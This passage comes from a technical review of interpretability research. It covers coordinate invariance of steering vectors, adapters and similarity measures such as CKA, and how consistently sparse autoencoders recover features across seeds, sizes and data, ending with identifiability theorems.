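Some findings should change with the coordinates, by a known rule. Sweeney tested this with *steering vectors*, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The vectors controlled sentiment, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Sweeney randomly reordered the residual stream's coordinates and flipped signs, then applied the same changes to the vectors. The vectors' effects on the model's preferences between pairs of texts stayed the same to within 0.0001 on average.

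When each vector's ten largest coordinates were listed by number before and after the change of coordinates, the two lists shared between 0 and 0.05 entries on average. This is no more than chance, since two random lists of ten from 2,048 coordinates would share 0.05 on average. Mapping the numbers back to the original coordinates recovers the original list. Sweeney confirmed this for a refusal direction in Llama 2 and for lists of the coordinates that contributed most to the outputs of four models, recovering all ten coordinates each time.

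A statement such as "coordinate 17 matters for refusal" is therefore meaningful only for a specified copy of the model. If an engineer rotates the stream instead of relabelling it, they can still convert the steering vector, but the list of ten coordinates has no equivalent.

Conversion has to use the whole rule. A *LoRA adapter* is a small addition to a model's weights that adapts the model to a task. Sweeney trained adapters to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, then moved them into relabelled copies of the same models. The table gives the adapters' accuracy.

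| Adapter | Qwen2.5-1.5B | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|
| In the original model | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| Moved with correct order and signs | 0.944 | 0.950 |
| Moved with correct order, signs ignored | 0.523 | 0.795 |
| Moved without conversion | 0.622 | 0.770 |
| No adapter | 0.525 | 0.740 |

Ignoring the signs reverses the adapter's effect on about half the coordinates. The correct and reversed parts cancel on average, so the result resembles the intended update no more than an unrelated update would.

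Sweeney also proves that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be converted exactly to new coordinates. If the encoder and decoder are transformed along with the coordinates, every latent keeps its activation on every input, and the training loss stays the same. So when two SAEs trained on the same activations disagree, the choice of coordinates cannot be the cause.

### What should a similarity measure ignore?

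To compare two networks, researchers usually avoid conversion and use a measure that is already invariant under some group of changes. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced *centred kernel alignment* (CKA) for this purpose. Let *X* and *Y* be the activations of two networks on the same inputs, with one row per input and each column's average subtracted. CKA compares the tables of dot products between inputs, *K* = *XX*ᵀ and *L* = *YY*ᵀ:

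$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}$$

A rotation leaves *K* unchanged, and multiplying all activations by one constant cancels between the numerator and denominator, so neither affects CKA. Stretching a single axis does. Suppose four inputs have activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the first coordinate is tripled. CKA between the old and new activations is 0.78, even though, if the activations lie between two linear maps, the second map can compensate for the stretch and keep the outputs the same. *Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA), which finds the combinations of coordinates in each network that correlate best, gives the maximum score of 1 because it is invariant under every invertible linear map.

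Kornblith and colleagues give two arguments against CCA, even where any invertible linear map of the activations can leave the outputs unchanged. First, if a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, and the inputs' activations are linearly independent, an invertible linear map can turn them into any other independent set. A measure that ignores all such maps must then give every pair of networks the same score. Second, stretching the activations affects training. Gradient descent learns fastest along directions of large variance, and networks trained from different seeds develop similar large principal components. CCA ignores the size of these components. This second argument concerns how networks learn, so someone interested only in what a network computes could reject it.

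*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) measures how such stretching affects the cosine similarity between activations, a common measure of how alike a network treats two inputs. Cain stretched the last hidden layer of two small image classifiers without changing the networks' outputs, and the cosines changed by an average of 0.13 in one network and 0.05 in the other. The lists of each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the stretch had an average overlap of 0.72, counting shared entries as a fraction of all entries in either list. Cain describes this as 28% of neighbours changing, but that measure counts each replacement twice, so the real figure is closer to two in ten. A stronger stretch would change more, so these results show that the effect exists but not how large it typically is.

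*Whitening* removes the ambiguity by rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction, but the result then depends on the data set.

Choosing a measure therefore includes choosing a group of allowed transformations. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) starts with this choice, then treats two sets of activations as the same if an allowed transformation turns one into the other. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that a larger group leaves fewer quantities to attribute to the network. The table applies this to the measurements above.

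| Measurement | Reordering and sign flips | Any rotation | One scale for all axes | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of the ten largest coordinates | changes | changes | same | changes |
| Component count from shuffled columns | same | changes | same | changes |
| Distances between activations | same | same | changes | changes |
| Cosines between activations | same | same | same | changes |
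| CKA | same | same | same | changes |
| CCA | same | same | same | same |

Symmetries in the inputs can complicate the choice of measure. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) considers inputs whose distribution stays the same under some transformation, such as points spread evenly around a circle. Two representations of such inputs can be equivalent for every later computation that respects the symmetry, even if they aren't rotations of each other. A measure based on dot products, such as CKA, may then show a difference between them that doesn't affect those computations.

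### Rescaling each layer separately

Rotations and linear maps change the axes within a layer. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) considers how a change of units from one layer to the next affects a *readout lens*. A lens converts an activation from the middle of a network into a score for each word in the vocabulary, to find out which concepts the model could already express at that depth. The *Jacobian lens* multiplies the activation by a matrix $J_\ell$, then applies the model's final normalization and output weights. The matrix describes how small changes to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ affect the final stream, averaged over many inputs.

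Now multiply the stream at each layer by a positive number $a_\ell$ that differs between layers. Every module reads the stream through a normalization that divides out its length, so one can adjust the network to compute the same function. The activations and the lens matrix become

$$\tilde h_\ell = a_\ell h_\ell, \qquad \tilde J_\ell = \frac{a_{\text{final}}}{a_\ell} J_\ell$$

The sizes of the matrices at different depths can thus follow any pattern, so a claim that the lens "grows stronger" at some layer because its matrix has larger entries has no basis in the network's function. The word scores do not change, because the product $\tilde J_\ell \tilde h_\ell$ differs from the original only by the factor $a_{\text{final}}$, which the final normalization removes. Using the same factor at every layer would leave $J_\ell$ unchanged, so it would not show this dependence on coordinates.

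Mazaheri checked this by doubling the stream from layer 20 onwards in Qwen3.5-9B. The average diagonal entry of the lens matrix exactly doubled at layer 19 and stayed the same at layer 20, while no output score changed by more than 0.000014. However, the rescaled network needs a multiplier on the stream between layers, which a standard transformer doesn't have. The argument therefore proves that the function doesn't determine the matrix's size, but not that two standard transformers could differ in this way.

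Two invariant measurements can still disagree. In a larger model, Mazaheri looked for the layer at which needing to know a passage's language most raised that language's rank among the lens's word scores. The effect peaked at layer 26 when measured as a percentile of the vocabulary, but at layer 41 when measured by the logarithm of the rank. In a vocabulary of 248,320, first and twenty-fifth place are almost the same percentile but far apart on the logarithmic scale. Rescaling the layers changes neither result, so the choice between them has to depend on what one wants to measure.

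## Does dictionary learning find the same features each time?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same layer of the same network can learn different dictionaries. Rotating the activations rotates the best dictionary with them, because the loss stays the same, as Sweeney's conversion shows. A single training run on the rotated activations might still produce a different dictionary, because the Adam algorithm depends on the axes.

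Stretching an axis can change which feature dictionary learning finds. Suppose a layer represents two features along perpendicular axes, with strengths 2 and 1. The features are equally common and never occur together, and the dictionary has only one latent. If the sparsity penalty is negligible, the best latent lies along the stronger feature, because missing that feature gives a squared error of 4, while missing the weaker one gives an error of 1. Stretching the weaker feature's axis by a factor of three raises its strength to 3, so the best latent switches to that feature.

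Stretching the values of an attention head can leave the network's outputs unchanged, so the best dictionary there depends on an arbitrary choice of units. In the residual stream of an RMSNorm model with absorbed gains, the only changes that leave the outputs the same are rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale. Rotations and reflections don't change the loss, and changing the scale has the same effect as changing λ, the strength of the penalty.

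Rescaling each coordinate before training can make dictionary learning depend on the axes again. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. They study networks that apply an S-shaped function to each coordinate, so the axes are already privileged. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) object to the same step in the residual stream, where they consider the axes arbitrary.

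When SAEs are trained in the same coordinates, differences in the features they find could still come from the random seed, the dictionary size, the rule that keeps activations sparse, or the training data.

### Different seeds

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so latent 500 of one SAE need not correspond to latent 500 of another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) therefore paired latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, measured here by the cosine of the angle between two latents' directions. They computed one pairing from the encoders and another from the decoders, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. This threshold allows an angle of up to 46 degrees but is far above chance,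 since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04.

Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 32,768 latents on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia 160M, a small language model. The SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random seeds. Two of them shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The conference version, published a year later (Paulo and Belrose, 2026), gives the same numbers.

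The result doesn't depend much on how the latents are paired, since letting several latents share a partner gave almost the same fraction. The cosines also formed two clusters, one high and one low, with the threshold between them. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no partner in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero.

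Some of the unshared latents seem meaningful. In an automated test of the latents' descriptions, shared latents scored higher on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. One unshared latent, which scored 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair for its contrast, so it isn't typical, but it shows that one run can miss an interpretable feature that another run finds.

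They attribute the differences to the loss having many local minima. The seed determines which one training reaches. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents, and longer training increased that fraction.

### Which latents reappear

A low overlap matters less if the latents that fail to reappear have little effect. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, using 96 SAEs that were trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 and differed only in their starting weights. These were *TopK* SAEs, which keep only the *k* largest latent activations for each token (here 64 out of 16,384) instead of using a sparsity penalty.

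For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Roughly half of the latents were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95% of them, and about 10% were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because they used a different model and layer and a smaller dictionary, and compared only decoder directions.

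To measure how much the unstable latents contribute, Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents at random and checked the effect on reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage. The unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Substrings were mentioned in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

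This makes the instability less worrying for someone who wants an overall picture of the model. An auditor has less reason to be reassured, because a latent for a rare but dangerous behaviour would also be active on few tokens and have little effect on average performance.

The individual directions of the unstable latents changed from run to run, but the subspace they occupied in one SAE closely matched the subspace they occupied in another, so they aren't simply noise. One possible explanation is that the SAEs learn different directions within the same subspace, much as two people can draw different axes on the same sheet of paper.

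Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. For the other 20, the data determined the plane but not the directions within it, and their latents reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2 the region is much larger than a plane. The unstable latents spread over about 60% of the stream's dimensions by one measure, and the stable ones over about 80%. Subspaces that large overlap substantially by chance, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement on a plane would be. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that the artificial example doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

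### The sparsity rule

The rule that keeps activations sparse affects how many latents reappear. The table compares four rules on GPT-2, with dictionaries of the same size. The original SAE uses the penalty λ‖*z*‖₁. *JumpReLU* sets activations to zero below a threshold learned for each latent, and *HierarchicalTopK* trains one SAE to work with several values of *k*.

| Sparsity rule | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
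|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The penalty gives by far the most repeatable dictionary, but that dictionary reconstructs the activations less well. JumpReLU explains as much variance as TopK with 80 active latents. It has only a third as many unstable latents but activates slightly more per token. More training helps only up to a point, and with TopK the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

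Paulo and Belrose also found TopK SAEs less repeatable than those trained with a sparsity penalty. Brzozowski and Chung report that Song, Muhamed and colleagues found the opposite in the settings they selected (*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). The findings may differ because SAEs contain different numbers of dead latents, which never activate, and including these in the comparison changes the result. To filter them out, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a latent as alive only if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine above 0.1.

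### Larger dictionaries

If small dictionaries merely left out some features, researchers could approach a complete list by training larger ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and *atomic*, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

Their method, *SAE stitching*, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE was missing information. If adding it makes the reconstruction worse, the two SAEs overlap, and the new latent should replace its nearest equivalents instead. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by their highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE. In GPT-2, latents with a similarity below 0.7 tended to improve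 the reconstruction.

Small SAEs miss some information. For example, of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in a smaller SAE with 768 latents. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 22% higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error was only 13% higher.

Larger dictionaries also had some latents that resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, as if they combined them. In the toy model of coloured shapes, the sparsity penalty favours such combinations once the SAE has enough latents for all nine. Under the TopK rule, if *k* is 1, only the nine combined latents can rebuild every picture. If *k* is 2, separate latents for colours and shapes can also rebuild every picture perfectly, so reconstruction error doesn't favour either dictionary.

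Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each of the other SAE's 49,152 directions. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE about the size of the meta-SAE.

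This is good evidence that latents in large SAEs are often not atomic, but it doesn't establish that the parts are the real units. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and someone had to choose its size too. Leask and colleagues therefore recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task.

### More data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, the table gives the share of latents that passed Paulo and Belrose's test. BatchTopK is a form of TopK that applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens instead of to each token.

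| Activations used | BatchTopK | ReLU with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction quality, by contrast, was only modestly worse than the reference at 5 million activations and very close to it at 25 million. One SAE can therefore reconstruct activations almost as well as another while having few latents that closely match the other's. Researchers who stop training once reconstruction stops improving may do so long before the latents have settled.

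A looser test finds more agreement. With 5 million activations, pairing latents by their encoders and by their decoders gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents, although the partners' directions were usually far apart. Partners can also differ in meaning. In one pair of ReLU latents, one responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, and the other to mathematical formatting.

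Ghosh and colleagues say that the number of training steps was fixed, but also that they used each activation only once, in batches of 2,048. At that batch size, 5 million activations provide about 2,400 steps and 500 million provide about 244,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from longer training rather than more varied data.

The SAEs also seem to have started from the same weights. In two of the three ReLU pairs the paper lists as examples, the latent has the same number in both SAEs (2782, for instance). If the SAEs had started from independent weights, the chance of this would be at most 1 in 16,384 for each pair. SAEs trained from different seeds would probably have matched less well.

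The features found also depend on the choice of data. Selecting activations that lie far apart, rather than choosing them at random, gave latents with better automated descriptions in 79% of comparisons, but worse reconstruction. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data agree in the limit, but they assume that the best dictionary is unique up to the order of its entries, which would need a separate proof.

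### Archetypal SAEs and shared starting points

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) proposed reducing instability by requiring every direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations, with no negative weights. This confines the directions to the region the data occupy, and they reported much more stable dictionaries for image models.

Brzozowski and Chung argue that the stability came from the starting point. The method first groups the activations into clusters and uses the cluster centres as the initial dictionary. Every run used the same centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training. Their agreement after training shows only that training didn't move them far apart. Brzozowski and Chung reserve the word *stabilization* for runs that start with different dictionaries and converge.

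They separated the two explanations by starting an ordinary TopK SAE from the same cluster centres. The table shows the average distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between paired directions in two runs. The image model is DINOv2, and the language model is Pythia 160M.

| SAE | Starting dictionary | Image model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | random | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal | cluster centres | 0.243 | 0.170 |
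| Ordinary | cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The ordinary SAE with the shared start was more stable than the archetypal one, so the constraint wasn't needed for stability. In a further test on the language model, both kinds of SAE started from random dictionaries. After 50 million tokens, the distance from each direction to its nearest neighbour in the other run averaged about 0.17 for ordinary SAEs and 0.35 for archetypal ones.

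Brzozowski and Chung also object to the metric, because a cosine measures angles from the origin and so depends on where the origin is. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. In Pythia, the average cosine between cluster centres fell from 0.36 to almost zero once they subtracted the mean activation. Fel and colleagues' paper describes a step that would have removed the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the published code.

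The ablation is convincing about the published comparison because it reproduces the stability without the constraint. It is weaker evidence against archetypal SAEs in general because it covers only one class of images and one layer of one language model, and includes no search for better settings.

Shared starting points may have affected other results too. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind used the same seed for every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection. They suspect this is why Balagansky and colleagues could match latents between neighbouring layers.

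A similar doubt arises when the networks themselves come from different seeds. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post by an independent researcher, compares nine copies of Pythia 70M. From the second block onwards, an SAE from one copy reconstructed the activations of the others worse than guessing their average would. After a rotation aligned the activations, the SAE explained 85% to 99% of their variance. The post concludes that the features are the same up to a rotation. However, the SAE also explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features match.

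The post also reports that, before any alignment, decoder directions have an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with their nearest matches in another copy's SAE. If the networks differ by a random rotation, such close agreement is hard to explain unless the SAEs started with the same directions and those directions barely changed during training.

### Features in random networks

Repeatability is one test of whether latents reflect something the network learned. Another is to train an SAE on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained weights of Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters with random numbers, trained SAEs on these models, and automatically scored descriptions of the latents.

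In the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. Scores fell almost to chance when each occurrence of a word received fresh random numbers in place of its usual vector, so the method can give low scores when there is nothing to describe. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse, because any particular word or topic is rare, and that a random network may preserve this sparsity. A plausible description of a feature can therefore reflect the text rather than anything the network learned.

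Latents from random networks mostly responded to one word or a few at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect if the network builds more abstract features. The average description score doesn't capture this difference.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the control and found that repeatability distinguishes trained models from random ones. In a random GPT-2, few latents reappeared across seeds, even though their descriptions could still score well. A latent's failure to reappear is therefore a useful warning sign, even when its description is good.

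Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random instead. They either fixed the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or kept each decoder direction's cosine with its starting direction above 0.8. On the usual measures, these restricted SAEs scored about the same as fully trained ones: 0.87 compared with 0.90 for interpretability, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for targeted edits to the model's knowledge. The cosine limit, the loosest of the restrictions, still leaves considerable room for learning because it lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees.

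They also tested four types of SAE on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, where some features were much more common than others. Each type explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

Latents that reappear across seeds aren't necessarily the units the network uses. In the toy model of coloured shapes, an SAE with nine latents could learn the same nine colour-shape combinations from every seed, although the model uses six directions. The dictionary would be consistent but wrong, just as a vortex criterion can be objective and still misclassify flow B.

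Controls work better for more specific claims. Patil and colleagues tested whether small networks that had learned to solve physics equations represented the individual terms of their equations. For Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow, a linear probe on the last hidden layer explained 66% of the variation in the diffusion term. The same probe explained less than 8% in 95% of the control networks, which were either untrained or trained to solve other equations. This result shows that training on the equation made the diffusion term much easier to read from the network, though it doesn't identify a unique set of features.

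## Under what conditions is there one correct dictionary?

When two training runs give different dictionaries, the activations may not determine a single dictionary, or they may determine one that training often fails to find. Several theorems give conditions under which a set of vectors determines the dictionary it came from. If real activations meet these conditions, the theorems are the best argument that features are objective.

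### How sparsity fixes the directions

Suppose each activation is *Az*, where the columns of *A* are feature directions and *z* lists how strongly each feature is present. For any rotation *R*,

$$Az = (AR^T)(Rz)$$

so unless something restricts *z*, the directions in *AR*ᵀ describe the data as well as those in *A*. Principal component analysis (PCA) removes most of this freedom by requiring perpendicular directions and uncorrelated strengths. But real features need not be perpendicular, and if the data vary equally along two components, any rotation within their plane is just as good.

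*Independent component analysis* instead requires the features' strengths to be statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that independence determines the features' directions, up to order and scale, if there are no more features than dimensions and at most one feature's strength follows a bell curve. The limit on bell curves is necessary because a round cloud of bell-shaped data looks the same from every angle, so it doesn't reveal the original directions.

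Sparsity can determine the directions even when there are more features than dimensions. If only one feature is active at a time, the activations lie on lines, and each line is a feature direction. If two are active at a time, the activations fill parts of planes, and two planes that share a feature cross along its direction. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) and Hillar and Sommer (2015) each proved that, for a fixed number of directions and a fixed limit on how many are active, sufficiently varied data fit only one dictionary.

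### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, extend these results to rival dictionaries of other sizes. They postulate that a model's representation of every input *x* has the form

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

where *A* has *M* columns of length 1, and *z*(*x*) has no negative entries and at most *K* nonzero ones. They call the columns *atoms*, and add two conditions.

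The first condition is that small sets of atoms are far from linearly dependent. For some fixed γ > 0, every list *v* with at most 2*K* nonzero entries must satisfy ‖*Av*‖ ≥ γ‖*v*‖. The activation then determines the strengths. If two different lists with *K* nonzero entries gave the same activation, their difference would have at most 2*K* nonzero entries and *A* would send it to zero, which would violate the condition.

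The other condition, *richness*, requires the strengths of every set of *K* atoms to vary so freely across the data that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all their combinations.

Suppose another dictionary meets the first condition and reproduces every activation exactly. If it has *M* directions and never uses more than *K* at once, it is the same as *A* up to the order of its entries. Whatever its size, it must sometimes use at least *K* directions at once, and if it has fewer than *M* directions, it must sometimes use at least 2*K*.

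The proof for a rival of the same size uses the crossing planes. The rival has only finitely many sets of *K* directions to account for all the activations built from any *K* atoms, so by richness one of those sets must span the same subspace as the atoms. Two sets of *K* atoms that share exactly one atom have subspaces that cross along that atom. The rival's matching subspaces cross along one of its own directions, so that direction lies on the same line as the shared atom, and because strengths can't be negative, it also points the same way. Repeating this for every atom matches the two dictionaries completely. Ruling out smaller rivals takes a longer counting argument. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and provide proofs checked by the proof assistant Lean.

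### Colours and shapes again

The toy model of coloured shapes has six directions, and each picture activates one colour and one shape, so *M* = 6 and *K* = 2. If every feature has strength 1 when present, all red triangles have the same activation. That single point lies on a line, so the richness condition fails. Nine latents, one for each colour-shape pair, then describe the data exactly with only one active at a time, and nothing in the activations is a reason to prefer the six directions.

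If the strengths vary independently, some red triangles have a strong colour and a faint shape, and others the reverse. Their activations fill part of a plane, which a single "red triangle" direction can't cover, so the nine combined latents fail as a dictionary. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because it requires every pair of atoms to occur and no picture is both red and blue. But the crossing argument requires only the pairs that do occur. The planes for red triangles and red squares cross along the "red" direction, and the same argument gives the other five directions. Whether six or nine features are correct therefore depends on how the strengths vary, which is determined by the network and its inputs, not by the researcher.

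An SAE can still miss the six directions, because ordinary training doesn't enforce the condition on linear dependence. A dictionary of fifteen latents, made up of the six directions and the nine combinations, breaks the condition because "red", "triangle" and "red triangle" lie in one plane. Yet the original SAE loss is lower for this dictionary. For a picture with colour strength 1 and shape strength 0.5, the six-latent dictionary has a penalty of 1.5, in units of λ. The fifteen-latent dictionary can represent the same picture with "red triangle" at 0.71 and "red" at 0.5, for a penalty of 1.21.

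### Dictionaries that are too small

Nobody knows how many atoms a real model has, and an SAE probably has fewer latents than that. Peng and colleagues' *recovery principle* covers this case. Number the atoms from the most common to the rarest, and let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs on which atom *i* is active. A dictionary with *m* directions approximately recovers every atom for which

$$p_i \ge C\,(p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \dots + p_M)$$

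where *C* doesn't depend on *m* or *M*. So an atom must be common compared with the combined frequency of all the atoms for which the dictionary has no room. As the dictionary grows, that combined frequency shrinks, and the dictionary recovers more atoms.

The theorem requires the dictionary's reconstruction error to be within a constant factor of the best possible, with the limit on active latents set to the true *K*. It also requires data in which no atom always accompanies another and the strengths of active atoms vary over their whole range. The coloured shapes with varying strengths meet both requirements on the data.

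Peng and colleagues explain the idea with the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, this person would also need a word for "no sidewalk". This vocabulary has two words, as many as "tree" and "sidewalk", but it makes descriptions longer.

The guarantee is weak in practice. If the frequencies fall off as 1/*i*², the number of atoms it covers grows only as the square root of *m*, so making the dictionary four times as large only doubles that number. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the guarantee covers.

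A further theorem allows one feature to imply another, as "cat" implies "pet". Here the directions are no longer unique, because for any λ ≥ 0

$$z_{\text{pet}}\,a_{\text{pet}} + z_{\text{cat}}\,a_{\text{cat}} = (z_{\text{pet}} + \lambda z_{\text{cat}})\,a_{\text{pet}} + z_{\text{cat}}\,(a_{\text{cat}} - \lambda a_{\text{pet}})$$

The "pet" latent is active on exactly the same inputs in both dictionaries, and so is the "cat" latent, but the direction of "cat" differs. The data therefore determine when "cat" is active but not its exact direction. Comparing directions could make two dictionaries seem different even when their latents are active on the same inputs.

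### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. Embedding models turn a whole text into one vector, mainly for use in search. The team trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the vectors of about 90 million texts, and matched latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

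If SAEs recover the most common atoms first, many latents of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. For SAEs of size 4,096, 72.6% of the latents reappeared in every larger one for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron. The table gives the Gemini results for three sizes, along with the share of latents that had a match in an SAE of the same size trained from another seed.

| Latents in the SAE | Matched in every larger SAE | Matched with another seed |
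|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 54.5% |

SAEs trained on different data should also share the atoms that are common in both data sets. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of training sets, including pairs with no source in common. At most 15% of principal components matched, and the share was usually close to zero.

The last prediction concerns general features that disappear as SAEs grow. In the smallest Gemini SAE, a single latent responded to words starting with "a", including 96% of those starting with "ab". In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" responded to only 24% of the "ab" words, because a separate latent responded to most of them instead. In the largest SAE, the best latent for "a" responded to 95% of them, and there was also a separate latent for "ab". Across word beginnings, places and species,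 both general and specific categories were easiest to find in the two largest SAEs. However, the dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use 128 active latents, as the largest did, instead of 32 or 64. The limit on active latents may therefore matter more than dictionary size.

These results support the theory, but some of them could have other explanations. Any method that picks up common patterns might find the same ones in different data sets. PCA is an easy baseline to beat, since its directions must be perpendicular and a change in the data can rotate many of them at once. SAEs trained on an untrained embedding model would be a harder baseline to beat.

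The high figures are compatible with the low overlap between seeds in other studies. Paulo and Belrose's 42% was for SAEs with 32,768 latents, and at that size Peng and colleagues' figure is only 54.5%, even with a looser matching rule that ignores the encoders. Paulo and Belrose also used a language model's activations for single tokens rather than whole texts. The sparsity setting can change the result too. Peng and colleagues' 72.6% fell to 58.7% when they retrained the smaller SAE with 128 active latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable latents in GPT-2 rose from 5% to 12% as the number of active latents increased from 32 to 80.

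The theory's guarantee covers only the common atoms, so large dictionaries can differ in their rare ones. In Peng and colleagues' SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, more common latents were indeed much more likely to reappear in larger SAEs.

A dictionary can also consist mostly of repeatable latents and still reconstruct the activations nearly as well. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the ones that reappeared most often to initialize a new SAE. After brief training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

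### The same directions, different activations

Even if two SAEs have the same directions, they can activate different latents on the same input. With the dictionary of fifteen latents, an SAE can encode a red triangle with colour and shape both at strength 1 as "red" plus "triangle", or as "red triangle" alone. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, an encoder can always be replaced by another that reconstructs the data to the same accuracy but activates different latents on some inputs.

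They therefore call an SAE nearly identifiable only if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same directions and nearly the same activations, up to order and sign. They prove that this holds under four conditions:

- The reconstruction error is small on almost every input.
- Latents that are active on any two inputs, taken together, are close to perpendicular.
- Latents occur in varied enough combinations that each one can be separated from the rest.
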